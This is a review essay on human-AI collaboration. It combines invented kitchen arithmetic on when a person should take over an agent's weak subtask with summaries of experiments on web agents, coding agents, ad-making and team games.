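*Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019) tested how people weigh their own work against their partner's when they carry out a physical task together. One person chose between two gaps in a wall and dragged a ball to it across a touchscreen, and the partner dragged it on to the goal. Barriers made the routes differ in length. When the shorter route for the pair meant a longer drag for the person choosing, they took it 97% of the time. When it meant a longer drag for the partner, they took it 85% of the time. When both routes were equally long in total, they took the longer part themselves 79% of the time. The findings held in a further experiment where only one partner ever chose, so people were not just counting on a returned favor.

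Someone could make these choices without thinking about the partner, by planning the whole route as if they would drag the ball alone. A later experiment, *Computing Joint Action Costs* (Török, Stanciu and colleagues, 2021), prevented this by having the partners work in separate areas, each with a circle and a square to fetch. The first person's choice of shape determined what the second had to fetch. The 120 participants gave their partner's distance almost as much weight as their own. They picked the shape with the shorter total distance 77% of the time, against 66% expected by chance. They picked the shape that made the two distances more equal no more often than chance.

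Strachan and Török (2020) asked whether people would make a partner do more work to be more efficient, even if this might seem unfair. Török and colleagues (2021) cite the results as support for the view that people put efficiency before fairness on each trial. Fairness does matter in other settings. In *Effort-based decision making in joint action*, Székely, Butterfill and Michael (2024) found that people match their partner's effort, and attributed this to a sense of fairness.

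Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, point out a problem with the dragging experiments. A shorter route takes less time as well as less effort, and neither partner can start the next trial until both have finished, so people who seem to be saving the pair's effort may only want to be done sooner. To separate these motives, Azaad and Sebanz let pairs choose between a goal to which one person drags one object and a goal to which each partner drags an object at the same time. Acting together doubles the total dragging but takes about as long as one person acting alone.

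Pairs preferred the closer goal even when it meant more dragging in total. They still somewhat preferred it when a single tap sent the objects to the goal instantly, so that distance added no time or effort. Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people try to save time and use distance as a rough guide to how long a task will take. Participants also liked acting together. When the two goals were equally far away, they chose the joint one more than half the time, although one person could have done the job alone.

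A wish to save time could alone explain many takeovers. An undelivered soup delays both partners, so a person in a hurry has a reason to deliver it whether or not they care about the agent's workload. But these experiments are limited evidence about covering for an agent. The partners were all human and about equally able, and anyone could see the distances at a glance, whereas people have to learn what an agent does badly. Azaad and Sebanz leave for future research how people divide work when one partner is less able.

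### Moving the weakness

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing which subtask the agent is weak at. It would need a kitchen like Cramped Room, where the person can do either job, and three versions of the agent. One delivers badly, one handles onions badly, and one does both well. The explanations then predict different changes in what the person does over the rounds:

| The person | Agent weak at deliveries | Agent weak at onions | Agent good at both |
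|---|---|---|---|
| covers for the agent | More deliveries | More onions | No steady change |
| likes delivering | More deliveries | More deliveries | More deliveries |
| wants a fair share | More deliveries | More onions | More of either job |

Without the third version, covering for the agent would look the same as wanting a fair share. The motives can also occur together, so compensation has to be measured by comparing versions. If people deliver somewhat more with the good agent and much more with the agent that delivers badly, the first increase reflects preference or practice, and only the increase beyond it is compensation.

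The experimenter would have to count what the person does as well as the person's share of the total. If the person delivers three soups per round and the agent delivers four, the person's share is 43%. If a weaker agent delivers only one, the person's share rises to 75%, even though the person still delivers three.

A role can outlast the reason for it. In *Strategic Task Decomposition in Joint Action* (Gordon, Knoblich and Pezzulo, 2023), pairs who had divided a task by color kept doing so after the advantages and disadvantages of that division had changed. A person who began delivering because the agent was bad at it might likewise go on delivering after the agent improves. Giving each version of the agent to different people avoids this problem. Moving the weakness to another subtask halfway through a session would still be worth adding, to measure how firmly people keep a role once the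 original weakness is gone. That would need many rounds, because most successful pairs in the unicorn game took about 20 to settle the first time.

Data from *Controllable Complementarity* come close to this test. In its hidden rounds, the agent's settings were random for each participant and then stayed the same, so some people had a partner that avoided deliveries and others had one that avoided onions, and nobody told them which. The published analysis covers scores, ratings and the settings people chose, but not who did which job. Counting each person's deliveries and onions in those rounds would give a first indication of whether people's roles follow the agent's weakness, although there were only three rounds per kitchen.

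## When taking over a subtask raises the team's output

A person who takes over the deliveries has less time for everything else. Whether the pair makes more soup depends on what the person stops doing and what the agent does with the time it gains. We can calculate the effect exactly for an invented kitchen with simple numbers.

### A kitchen with two jobs

Suppose every soup requires two jobs, filling a pot and delivering the soup. The agent fills a pot in 10 seconds but takes 40 seconds to deliver, so delivery is its weak subtask. The person takes 10 seconds for either job. There are enough pots that nobody has to wait for soup to cook, the person and the agent never block each other, and passing work between them takes no time.

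If each cook makes whole soups alone, the person needs 10 + 10 = 20 seconds per soup and makes 3 a minute. The agent needs 10 + 40 = 50 seconds per soup and makes 1.2 a minute. Together they make 4.2 a minute.

Now the person takes over all the deliveries and leaves the pots to the agent. Each cook spends 10 seconds on each soup, so the pair makes 6 a minute, 43% more than before. The person is no busier, since they worked the full minute in both arrangements.

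The opposite division works badly. The person could fill 6 pots a minute, but the agent takes 40 seconds to deliver each soup, so the pair delivers only 60 / 40 = 1.5 soups a minute. Delivery is now the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole process.

If the person is slower, a complete takeover lowers the pair's output. Suppose the person needs 25 seconds to deliver a soup, perhaps because they are new to the controls. They are still much faster than the agent. When the two work side by side, the person needs 35 seconds per soup and makes 1.71 a minute, so the pair makes 1.71 + 1.2 = 2.91. If the person takes over every delivery, the pair makes only 60 / 25 = 2.4. Each minute, the agent spends 24 seconds filling the pots for those soups and is idle for the other 36 because the person can't keep up.

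The pair does best with a partial takeover, in which the person only delivers, and the agent fills every pot and delivers in its spare time. If they make *x* soups a minute, the agent spends 10*x* seconds filling pots. That leaves it 60 − 10*x* seconds, enough for (60 − 10*x*) / 40 deliveries. The person adds 2.4 deliveries, and the total has to equal *x*:

*x* = 2.4 + (60 − 10*x*) / 40 = 3.9 − 0.25*x*

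So *x* = 3.9 / 1.25 = 3.12. The agent is a slow deliverer, but its 0.72 deliveries a minute are still worth having.

| Soups per minute | Person delivers in 10 seconds | Person delivers in 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, each making whole soups | 4.2 | 2.91 |
| Person delivers, agent only fills | 6 | 2.4 |
| Person only fills, agent delivers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Person delivers, agent fills and delivers in its spare time | 6 (no spare time) | 3.12 |

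With either person, the best division of work follows comparative advantage, which depends on how many pots each cook could fill in the time they take to deliver one soup. That number is 40 / 10 = 4 for the agent, 25 / 10 = 2.5 for the slower person, and 1 for the faster person. The pair therefore gives up fewer pots when the person makes the delivery.

This reasoning holds even if the person is slower than the agent at both jobs. Someone who needs 20 seconds to fill a pot and 50 to deliver a soup also gives up filling 2.5 pots for each delivery. If this person and the agent each filled and delivered their own soups, the pair would make 2.06 soups a minute. If the person only delivers, while the agent fills every pot and delivers in its spare time, they make 2.16. The person can therefore raise the pair's output by making deliveries, even though the agent delivers faster.

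### When the takeover pays

Comparative advantage determines which job the person should take on, but how much of it they should do depends on whether they have time to spare. With this agent and a person who fills pots in 10 seconds, taking over every delivery beats working side by side only if the person can deliver in less than about 18 seconds. At about 18 seconds, both arrangements give roughly 3.35 soups a minute. Anyone who takes longer should leave some deliveries to the agent.

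The person may also have spare time because they have to wait for the agent. If the agent keeps delivering and never fills a pot, a person who does either job in 10 seconds waits for 45 seconds of every minute. If they fill and deliver extra soups in that time, output rises from 1.5 to 3.75 soups a minute without any change in what the agent does.

Handovers also have to be quick. When one cook finishes what the other began, someone has to notice that the soup is ready and get to it, which takes time. If each handover adds 3 seconds to a delivery, the slower person's partial takeover loses its whole advantage, because deliveries then take 28 seconds and output falls back to 2.91. The faster person's complete takeover keeps some advantage until the added time reaches a little over 4 seconds.

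Finally, the agent must have other useful work to do and switch to it. If it stands idle once the person has taken over the deliveries, the faster person makes 3 soups a minute alone, compared with 4.2 side by side, and the slower person makes 1.71, compared with 2.91. An agent with a fixed policy won't necessarily start filling pots when someone else delivers. The partial takeover is even more demanding, because the agent has to put filling first and deliver only when no pot needs filling.

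Taking over a subtask doesn't raise the team's output if the agent has no weak subtask. If the agent also delivers in 10 seconds, the pair makes 6 soups a minute whether they work side by side or divide the subtasks. That could explain the flat score in the Overcooked study by McDonald and Gonzalez.

The invented kitchen also assumes that the quality of one cook's work doesn't affect the other, which is rarely true of writing or planning. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, simulated tasks where one partner builds on the other's decisions. Joint performance was highest when a high-performing human went first and the AI refined the result. When the AI went first, the benefit of combining the two fell rapidly once their tasks depended very strongly on each other. Sen and Jakkaraju programmed both partners, including a simulated human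 that tended to favor recent information, so the result shows why the order of work can matter but doesn't establish the best order for real people.

### Making ads with an AI partner

Real tasks seldom divide neatly into subtasks, but making advertisements came fairly close in a large experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025). The output could be counted, and the AI agent was better at one part of the job than another. The experiment randomly paired people with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 2,310 people who completed the task, the analysis covers 2,234, because it excludes human pairs in which one partner had dropped out.

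Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, choose from a set of stock images and generate new ones. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad. Nobody told participants until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, though 94.5% of those with an AI partner recognized it as one.

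People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs, about 5.8 compared with 3.9. But the two people in a human pair together submitted about 7.6, so human-AI pairs submitted 24% fewer ads per pair. The per-person comparison would matter to an employer who pays by the hour, and the per-pair comparison to someone who wants to know whether an AI can fully replace a human partner.

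Neither comparison shows how much the AI added. Ju and Aral point out that no one in the experiment worked alone, so we don't know whether someone working alone would have made fewer than 5.8 ads in the same time or just as many.

People working with an AI made 73% fewer text edits than people in human pairs, sent 56% more messages, and made about 6.6 more image edits each. The drop in their writing was probably smaller than the first figure suggests, because the count includes every small change, and typing one sentence involves many. Measured in characters, the partner's share of the writing rose only from 50% in human pairs to 58% with an AI.

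A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The text from human-AI pairs scored 0.32 points higher than the text from human pairs, and the images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they appeared nearly five million times. The ads from the two kinds of pairs did not differ significantly in how often people clicked on them or in cost per click. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks, so the AI's writing may have helped in a way the averages don't show.

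The shift from text to images has simpler explanations than people taking over the images because the AI was bad at them. The AI wrote much of the text, which left people more time for images regardless of how well it handled them. People also finished more ads each, and more ads need more images. Ju and Aral suggest that participants may have trusted the AI's image suggestions less than its writing, but they did not measure that trust.

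The lower image ratings also don't show whether people fully made up for the AI's weakness. Human pairs may have made better images because two people can discuss which picture looks better, and one person may be unable to replace that discussion even by working hard on the images. As with the deliveries in Overcooked, an experimenter would have to vary only the suspected weakness to find out. Ju and Aral recommend a similar design, in which the AI's capability varies while the type of partner stays the same.

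There is better evidence that people responded to what the AI did well. After they praised its work in the chat, the AI's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Similar praise made no significant difference in human pairs. Writing was the AI's strong subtask, and people who left more of it to the AI produced better-rated text. But they also submitted fewer ads, perhaps because some of them were less engaged in the task. These links are correlations, since participants chose how much to delegate.

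### Web tasks with a pause button

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison with people working alone, which the ad experiment lacked. CowPilot is a browser extension in which an agent and a person carry out a task on a website together. The agent proposes its next step, highlights where on the page it will act, and goes ahead unless the person objects within five seconds. The person can also pause the agent, take some steps by hand, and let it resume with a record of what they did.

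In one task, the agent was looking for a post in a forum called "space" and got stuck on the list of forums. The person took over for a single step and opened the right forum, and the agent then found the post and went on to its comments. The handover took little time or effort, and the agent still had useful work to do afterwards, so the main conditions from the kitchen were met.

Ou and colleagues tested the extension on 27 tasks from a standard benchmark, using GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B:

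| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

When people worked with a GPT-4o agent, they took only 15.2% of the steps, and the success rate was about double what the agent achieved alone. People mostly stepped in when the agent repeated an action that didn't work or made an obvious mistake, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

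With Llama, people took 47% of the steps, and the pair completed fewer tasks than a person alone. The person still saved effort, taking 4.2 steps instead of 9.9. But the agent completed almost nothing without help, so it was not much use elsewhere, and some of its mistakes may have gone unnoticed or been hard to undo.

These numbers are rough. The human participants were three of the authors, who knew the tool and may have remembered tasks from one setting to the next. The gap between 95% and 89% is fewer than two of the 27 tasks. Both models date from 2024, and web agents have improved a great deal since.

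A count of steps also leaves out the time people spend watching the agent. In the kitchen, the person can fill a pot while the agent is busy. But someone who has five seconds to stop a wrong click has to watch the screen, so they may press fewer buttons without finishing sooner.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) did record times in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each used CowPilot for ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing. They were in control for an average of 24 of 117 seconds on the set tasks and 14 of 86 seconds on their own. Based on the averages per task, they took 18% and 13% of the steps, respectively. These shares are close to the figure from the earlier study, but the paper's overall totals imply 35%, and Guo and colleagues do not reconcile the two.

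Only some of these interventions covered for a weakness in the agent. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, or struggled with a complicated menu, but also when it had done nothing wrong and their own instructions were incomplete. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and remember that they prefer a certain brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one.

Guo and colleagues sorted users into four styles, two of which resemble arrangements in the kitchen. "Collaborative" users stepped in fairly early, fixed something and returned control to the agent. "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves, so the term covers more than taking over a weak subtask. The collaborative style gives the agent more chance to be useful elsewhere, but the study analyzed when and why people intervened and did not test which style led to more completed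 tasks. A user who finishes the last two steps alone may have judged that resuming the agent would take longer.

### How people step in on coding agents

Coding agents provide much larger samples of ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Each turn consists of a user's prompt and the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed.

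Users rarely repaired the agent's code by hand. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the version the user saved to the project, users discarded 29.8%, and the agents themselves rewrote 8.1%, typically after the user had complained. Users overwrote the remaining 2.7% or so directly. Some users may have discarded code and written their own version from scratch, so the true rate of takeover could be higher. Even so, users seem to have responded to bad code mostly by telling the agent to try again or leaving its work out.

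A player in Overcooked often has to deliver the soup themselves because they cannot tell a fixed agent to go back for it. A programmer can describe a fault in a sentence and let the agent redo the work. This makes sense if describing the fault takes the programmer much less time than fixing it, and if the agent has some chance of getting it right.

In about a third of the sessions, the user and the agent both wrote part of the final code. These mixed sessions were also the fastest:

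| Who wrote the saved code | Median minutes per 100 lines |
|---|---|
| User and agent | 5.5 |
| User only, with the agent helping in other ways | 7.6 |
| Agent (at least 99% of lines) | 10.7 |

Code written almost entirely by agents also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as jointly written code. Both results are consistent with people taking over the parts that agents do badly. However, users chose how to work, so those who contributed code themselves may have been more skilled or had more suitable tasks. Baumann and colleagues also warn that session time is an imperfect measure of the time people spend. Longer programs are not necessarily better, so lines per minute are a much weaker measure of output than soups.

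People can step in more often even when the agent is no worse. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users are also about twice as likely to let it run without approving each action. They seem to have replaced constant checking with occasional intervention, which would free some of their time for other work.

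The same analysis used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 7% of cases, users had received enough help to continue on their own, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the program. Only these last two groups resemble takeovers, and neither necessarily reflects a weakness in the agent. A developer may prefer to run the final test even if the agent would run it well.

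Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that people cover less for a better agent, but the staff also had four months to learn how to use it. *SWE-Together* (2026) avoids that problem by testing different coding agents with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part. Agents that performed better needed fewer corrections. However, the simulated user could not edit files, so it had to make every correction through the agent and could not take over a subtask itself.

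Users and coding agents also divide the work at a higher level. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which a classifier identified the important decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Comparative advantage could explain this split, since users know what they want and the agent can write code quickly. But users would probably keep many of the planning decisions even if the agent planned very well, because it is their project, so the split doesn't measure how much they cover for bad planning.

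### Who does better alone

The kitchen calculations compare the pair's output with what each cook could do alone, and many experiments on human-AI decisions make a similar comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

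On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Studies that found an advantage over people alone also seemed more likely to be published, so the 0.64 figure may be too high.

Whether combining people and AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either, beating people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they were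 right only 69% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Their hypothesis agrees with the findings on how people discover an agent's weaknesses. Someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one is more likely to notice which part the agent does badly and less likely to interfere with the parts it does well.

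CowPilot shows why the average is a poor guide to any single pair. A person alone did better than either agent, so based on the average pattern, both human-agent teams should have beaten the person. The team with GPT-4o did, scoring 95% against the person's 89%, but the team with Llama did not. Pairing an agent with a person who outperforms it helps only if the agent can still contribute something.

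The type of task mattered too. Combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner when people chose among fixed options, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work benefits because it combines routine parts that an AI can do well with parts that need human insight. This is essentially an argument from comparative advantage, although most of the experiments did not measure who was better at which part.

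These experiments provide little direct evidence about takeovers. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so both worked on the same question instead of dividing the job. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their four results showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better partner alone, which was not statistically significant. Because the researchers made these assignments, participants did not have to find the AI's weak subtask themselves.

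## When people step in too much, or not at all

In the invented kitchen, the person knows how fast the agent does each job. In practice, people act on what they believe about an agent, and only if the result matters enough to them. They may step in when the agent is doing fine because they misjudge it, or ignore a real weakness because they aren't motivated enough to help. Even someone who is right about the weakness can step in too much, since taking over every delivery may make them the bottleneck.

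### Flying with Alice

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One pilot moved it left and right, another moved it up and down, and the third set the speed. Each pilot saw only part of the view, and random turbulence pushed the ship off course. Each run had five large rings, then five medium, then five small. It ended as soon as the ship hit or missed a ring, or when time ran out.

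Ten of the teams had three people who were new to the task. In the other twelve, two newcomers flew with "Alice", which the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who was an expert at the task and used a voice changer. Alice always controlled the speed.

Over three sessions, teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings than all-human teams. The difference was significant for the medium and small rings but not for the large ones. Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm when the task is harder.

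The rules of the game probably exaggerate this pattern. A team that missed a large ring never got to try the small ones, so early mistakes also lowered the number of small rings it cleared. Suppose one team has a 95% chance of clearing any ring it reaches, whatever the size, and another has a 93% chance. The first team would clear only about 6% more large rings than the second, but over 30% more small ones.

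Qin and colleagues also counted how often people pressed their controls in the four seconds around each ring. Both human pilots pressed more often when teamed with Alice than people in the same roles did on all-human teams. Alice pressed about as often as a human speed pilot. The researchers interpret the extra presses as overcompensation and argue that it disrupted the team.

Some of their other results fit this interpretation poorly. Trust in Alice rose from session to session, and by the third, people rated Alice about as helpful as all-human teams rated their own speed pilot. If distrust had caused the extra presses, the presses should have faded as trust grew, but they were significant in all three sessions. They were clearest on the large and medium rings, even though the two kinds of team scored about equally well on the large rings. People who flew with Alice also spoke less and had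 wider pupils, a sign of arousal, which fits the simpler explanation that they were tense.

The two kinds of team also differed in more than what people believed about the third pilot:

- Qin and colleagues ran them in separate phases of the study, with different participants.
- Alice was an expert who used a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the speed pilots on human teams were beginners in headsets. An expert may have flown faster, which would have given the other two less time to line up each ring and more reason to press.
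- The analysis includes 12 of the 13 teams with Alice but only 10 of the 23 all-human teams. Eight human teams had technical problems, and five had a member who couldn't complete all the sessions. The teams that remained may have been more committed than average.

To measure the effect of the "AI" label alone, a study would need the same expert to fly with every team, posing as an AI for half of them and as another participant for the rest.

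### How extra corrections make things worse

Overcompensation is still a real danger when several people steer the same thing. Suppose two pilots can both move a ship sideways, and it is 10 meters too far to the right. At each step, both see the error and correct a fraction *g* of it, without knowing what the other is doing. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 2*g*. In the table, a minus sign means that the ship is too far to the left:

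| Each pilot corrects | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the error | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 120% | 10 | −14 | 19.6 | −27.4 |

A pilot who thinks their partner is useless has good reason to correct the whole error. This works perfectly if the partner does nothing. If the partner also corrects the whole error, the ship swings from side to side forever, and if both correct slightly more than the whole error, the swings grow. Whether the pilot is right to correct the whole error therefore depends on whether their belief about the partner is true.

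In the study with Alice, each direction had only one pilot, so two people could not correct the same error. A single pilot can still overshoot in much the same way if the ship responds with a delay. A pilot who presses, sees no change yet and presses again has made two corrections for one error. Speed also connects the pilots' jobs, because a faster ship moves further before a correction takes effect.

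It is unclear whether this happened, because a count of presses doesn't show who overshot. The count also doesn't measure how much people steered, because Qin and colleagues counted each press as one action however long it lasted. A pilot who tapped five times may have moved the ship less than one who held a single long press.

### A better player and a worse team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested a real automated player instead of a disguised human. They used a cooking game from Super Mario Party that has a built-in AI player. Players rush to collect ingredients for a recipe. Kogut described the experiment in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024). Each person first played four one-minute rounds alone so the researchers could measure their skill. Then 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. Two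 teams shared each screen, and all four characters had to avoid running into each other. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the AI.

When playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better than the AI. But in the first round after the AI replaced a team member, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. If solo results added up, replacing an average person with the AI would have raised a team's output by about 9%, from 12.8 ingredients per round to 13.9. The gap between teams with the AI and teams that had kept both members halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last one. Over all six rounds, teams with the AI collected about three fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members.

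Before running the experiment, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut had predicted in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (2019) that an AI would interfere with the routines a team had built up, so the drop did not surprise them. But Dell'Acqua says in Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025) that a new human also causes some disruption, and he describes the drop as an adjustment cost from which teams recovered fairly quickly.

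Kogut argues that adding the AI to one team also hurt the other team on the screen, which did worse in the first round even though neither of its members had changed. He says this spillover occurred only with the AI and accounted for half of the two teams' combined loss.

According to Columbia Business School's summary of the study, people playing alongside the AI also ran into other characters more often, were worse at anticipating each other's movements, and became less productive individually. In surveys, they reported less trust, and they distrusted the AI more after playing with it. Kogut says that motivation and effort fell too, and that 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team got a bonus for playing well.

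It is hard to tell how much of the loss came from lower effort. Someone who keeps bumping into other characters will collect fewer ingredients however hard they try. The surveys suggest that people did try less, but the collisions could have caused that by making them less motivated.

Teams with low or medium skill accounted for most of the drop in performance, while the best players' teams collected slightly more ingredients after gaining an AI teammate. Perhaps skilled players need less attention for their own character and can watch the others more closely.

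This AI was very good at fetching ingredients, so it had no weak subtask in the usual sense, and people had little reason to do its job for it. But it coordinated badly with the other players. A person could have compensated by learning its routes and keeping out of its way, as people did with some of the self-play agents in Overcooked. The recovery over six rounds may be partly due to people doing this.

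### Recruiters who worked harder with a weaker AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found that some people put in more effort when they worked with an AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked them to choose which of 44 applicants to interview for a software position, judging only the applicants' math ability. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against the applicant's actual math score.

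Recruiters worked either alone or with one of three AIs, which recommended whether to interview each applicant. One AI was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third almost always. Recruiters knew their AI's accuracy in advance. They first judged four applications without it and eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy on those.

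The following results, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, are estimates that adjust for differences between them:

| Recruiter's help | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Weaker AI (75% accurate) | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Better AI (85% accurate) | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

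Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI. They did not open significantly more of the applicant's details, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen. The difference shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the 32 applications to 8 in the second, while accuracy did not fall. The shrinking difference could be due to practice, or it could be an early sign of the fatigue that covering for an agent can cause.

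Dell'Acqua explains the effect with a model in which recruiters weigh accuracy against effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Studying an application closely always leads to the correct decision, but the effort subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.8. Following the AI takes no effort, so it is worth 0.75 if the AI is right 75% of the time and 0.85 if it is right 85% of the time. The recruiter with the weaker AI therefore studies every application and is always right, while the recruiter with the better AI follows it and is right only 85% of the time. In the full model, the AI gives a stronger signal about some applicants than others, and the recruiter studies only the doubtful cases.

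The model assumes that close study always gives the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua chose the assumption for simplicity and expects the same tension when effort merely improves a decision. The value of the extra effort then depends on how much people can add, and here they seem to have added little. The one-point difference in correct decisions between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better AI was far from significant. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a 10-point scale that also counted their confidence, and even there the difference was borderline. Most of the benefit came from experienced recruiters.

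Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the paper's title also suggests that the better AI made people careless. Recruiters with the weaker AI worked longer than everyone else.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, Jason Collins (2024) points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the better AI. Instead, they rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applicants and were right 74% of the time. These figures imply that about 18 of the 26 rejections overruled correct advice and only about 8 caught a mistake. The AI made 15 mistakes per 100 applicants, so the recruiters missed about 7 of them, nearly half, even though they stepped in too often.

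For the weaker AI, the same calculation implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes per 100 applicants but overruled correct advice about as often. That is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time by themselves, so the breakdown is approximate at best. But it fits Collins's observation that their interventions cancelled out, leaving them about as accurate as the AI alone.

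Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have responded to the wording instead of the number. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

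### Why effort rises in one setting and falls in another

The recruiting and Super Mario experiments both fit the social compensation hypothesis, that people work harder when they expect a partner to do badly. The recruiters and the players seem to have reacted to AI in opposite ways, but they had very different partners. The AI in the game outplayed almost everyone, so it was more like the better and near-perfect recruiting AIs than the weaker one. Neither of those two stronger AIs led recruiters to spend more time than they would have without an AI.

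The spacecraft study is harder to reconcile with the Super Mario game. Alice and the Super Mario AI were both highly skilled, and people were wary of both at first, yet the pilots pressed their controls more while the players reported less effort. One reason may be that a pilot cannot leave the work to a partner. If the person steering up and down stops paying attention, the ship soon misses a ring and the run ends. A Super Mario player who slows down loses a few ingredients, but a strong partner keeps collecting.

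Pay may matter for the same reason. The Super Mario bonus depended on the team's performance, so players who made less effort could still benefit from their partner's work. Recruiters earned their bonus through their own accuracy, which gave them a reason to make up for the AI's mistakes instead of accepting them. The bonus can't explain why recruiters with the weaker AI worked longest, though, since every group had the same one.

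People also need to know what is going wrong. The recruiters knew how often their AI failed but not when, so they had good reason to look harder at every application. In the game, everyone could see a collision, but it involved two characters, so a player couldn't easily tell who should have moved. It is also hard to tell whether a ship missed a ring because it was going too fast or steering badly. People who cannot identify the fault may try harder at everything or decide that trying harder is pointless.

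Finally, extra effort helps only if the person can apply it to the part that is failing. A recruiter could overrule the AI on any applicant. The pilots couldn't control the speed, so if they thought Alice was flying badly, they could only work their own controls harder. Super Mario players could fetch more ingredients themselves, but they couldn't make the AI step aside, and rushing around a crowded kitchen would probably have caused more collisions.

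These explanations rest on a comparison of three experiments that differ in many other ways, including how the researchers measured effort. Researchers could test the explanations in the game by paying some players for their own ingredients and others for the team's, and giving half of each group an AI that ignores one type of ingredient. If pay matters most, players paid for their own ingredients should try harder than the others, whichever AI they have. If a visible gap that they can fill matters most, players should try harder with the AI that leaves one, however they are paid.

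## How a good team score can hide a weak agent

When a person covers for an agent, the team score can rise, and an evaluator who sees only the score may credit the agent. In the invented kitchen, the pair made 6 soups a minute after the person took over the deliveries, even though the agent needed 40 seconds to deliver a soup. Because the person was making every delivery, the score no longer depended on the agent's delivery skill. The same person would also reach 6 with an agent that delivers in 10 seconds or one that cannot deliver at all, as long as it fills pots just as fast.

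The three agents would perform very differently without that person. If each worked with a copy of itself, the pair of slow deliverers would make 2.4 soups a minute, the pair of fast ones would make 6, and the pair that cannot deliver would make none.

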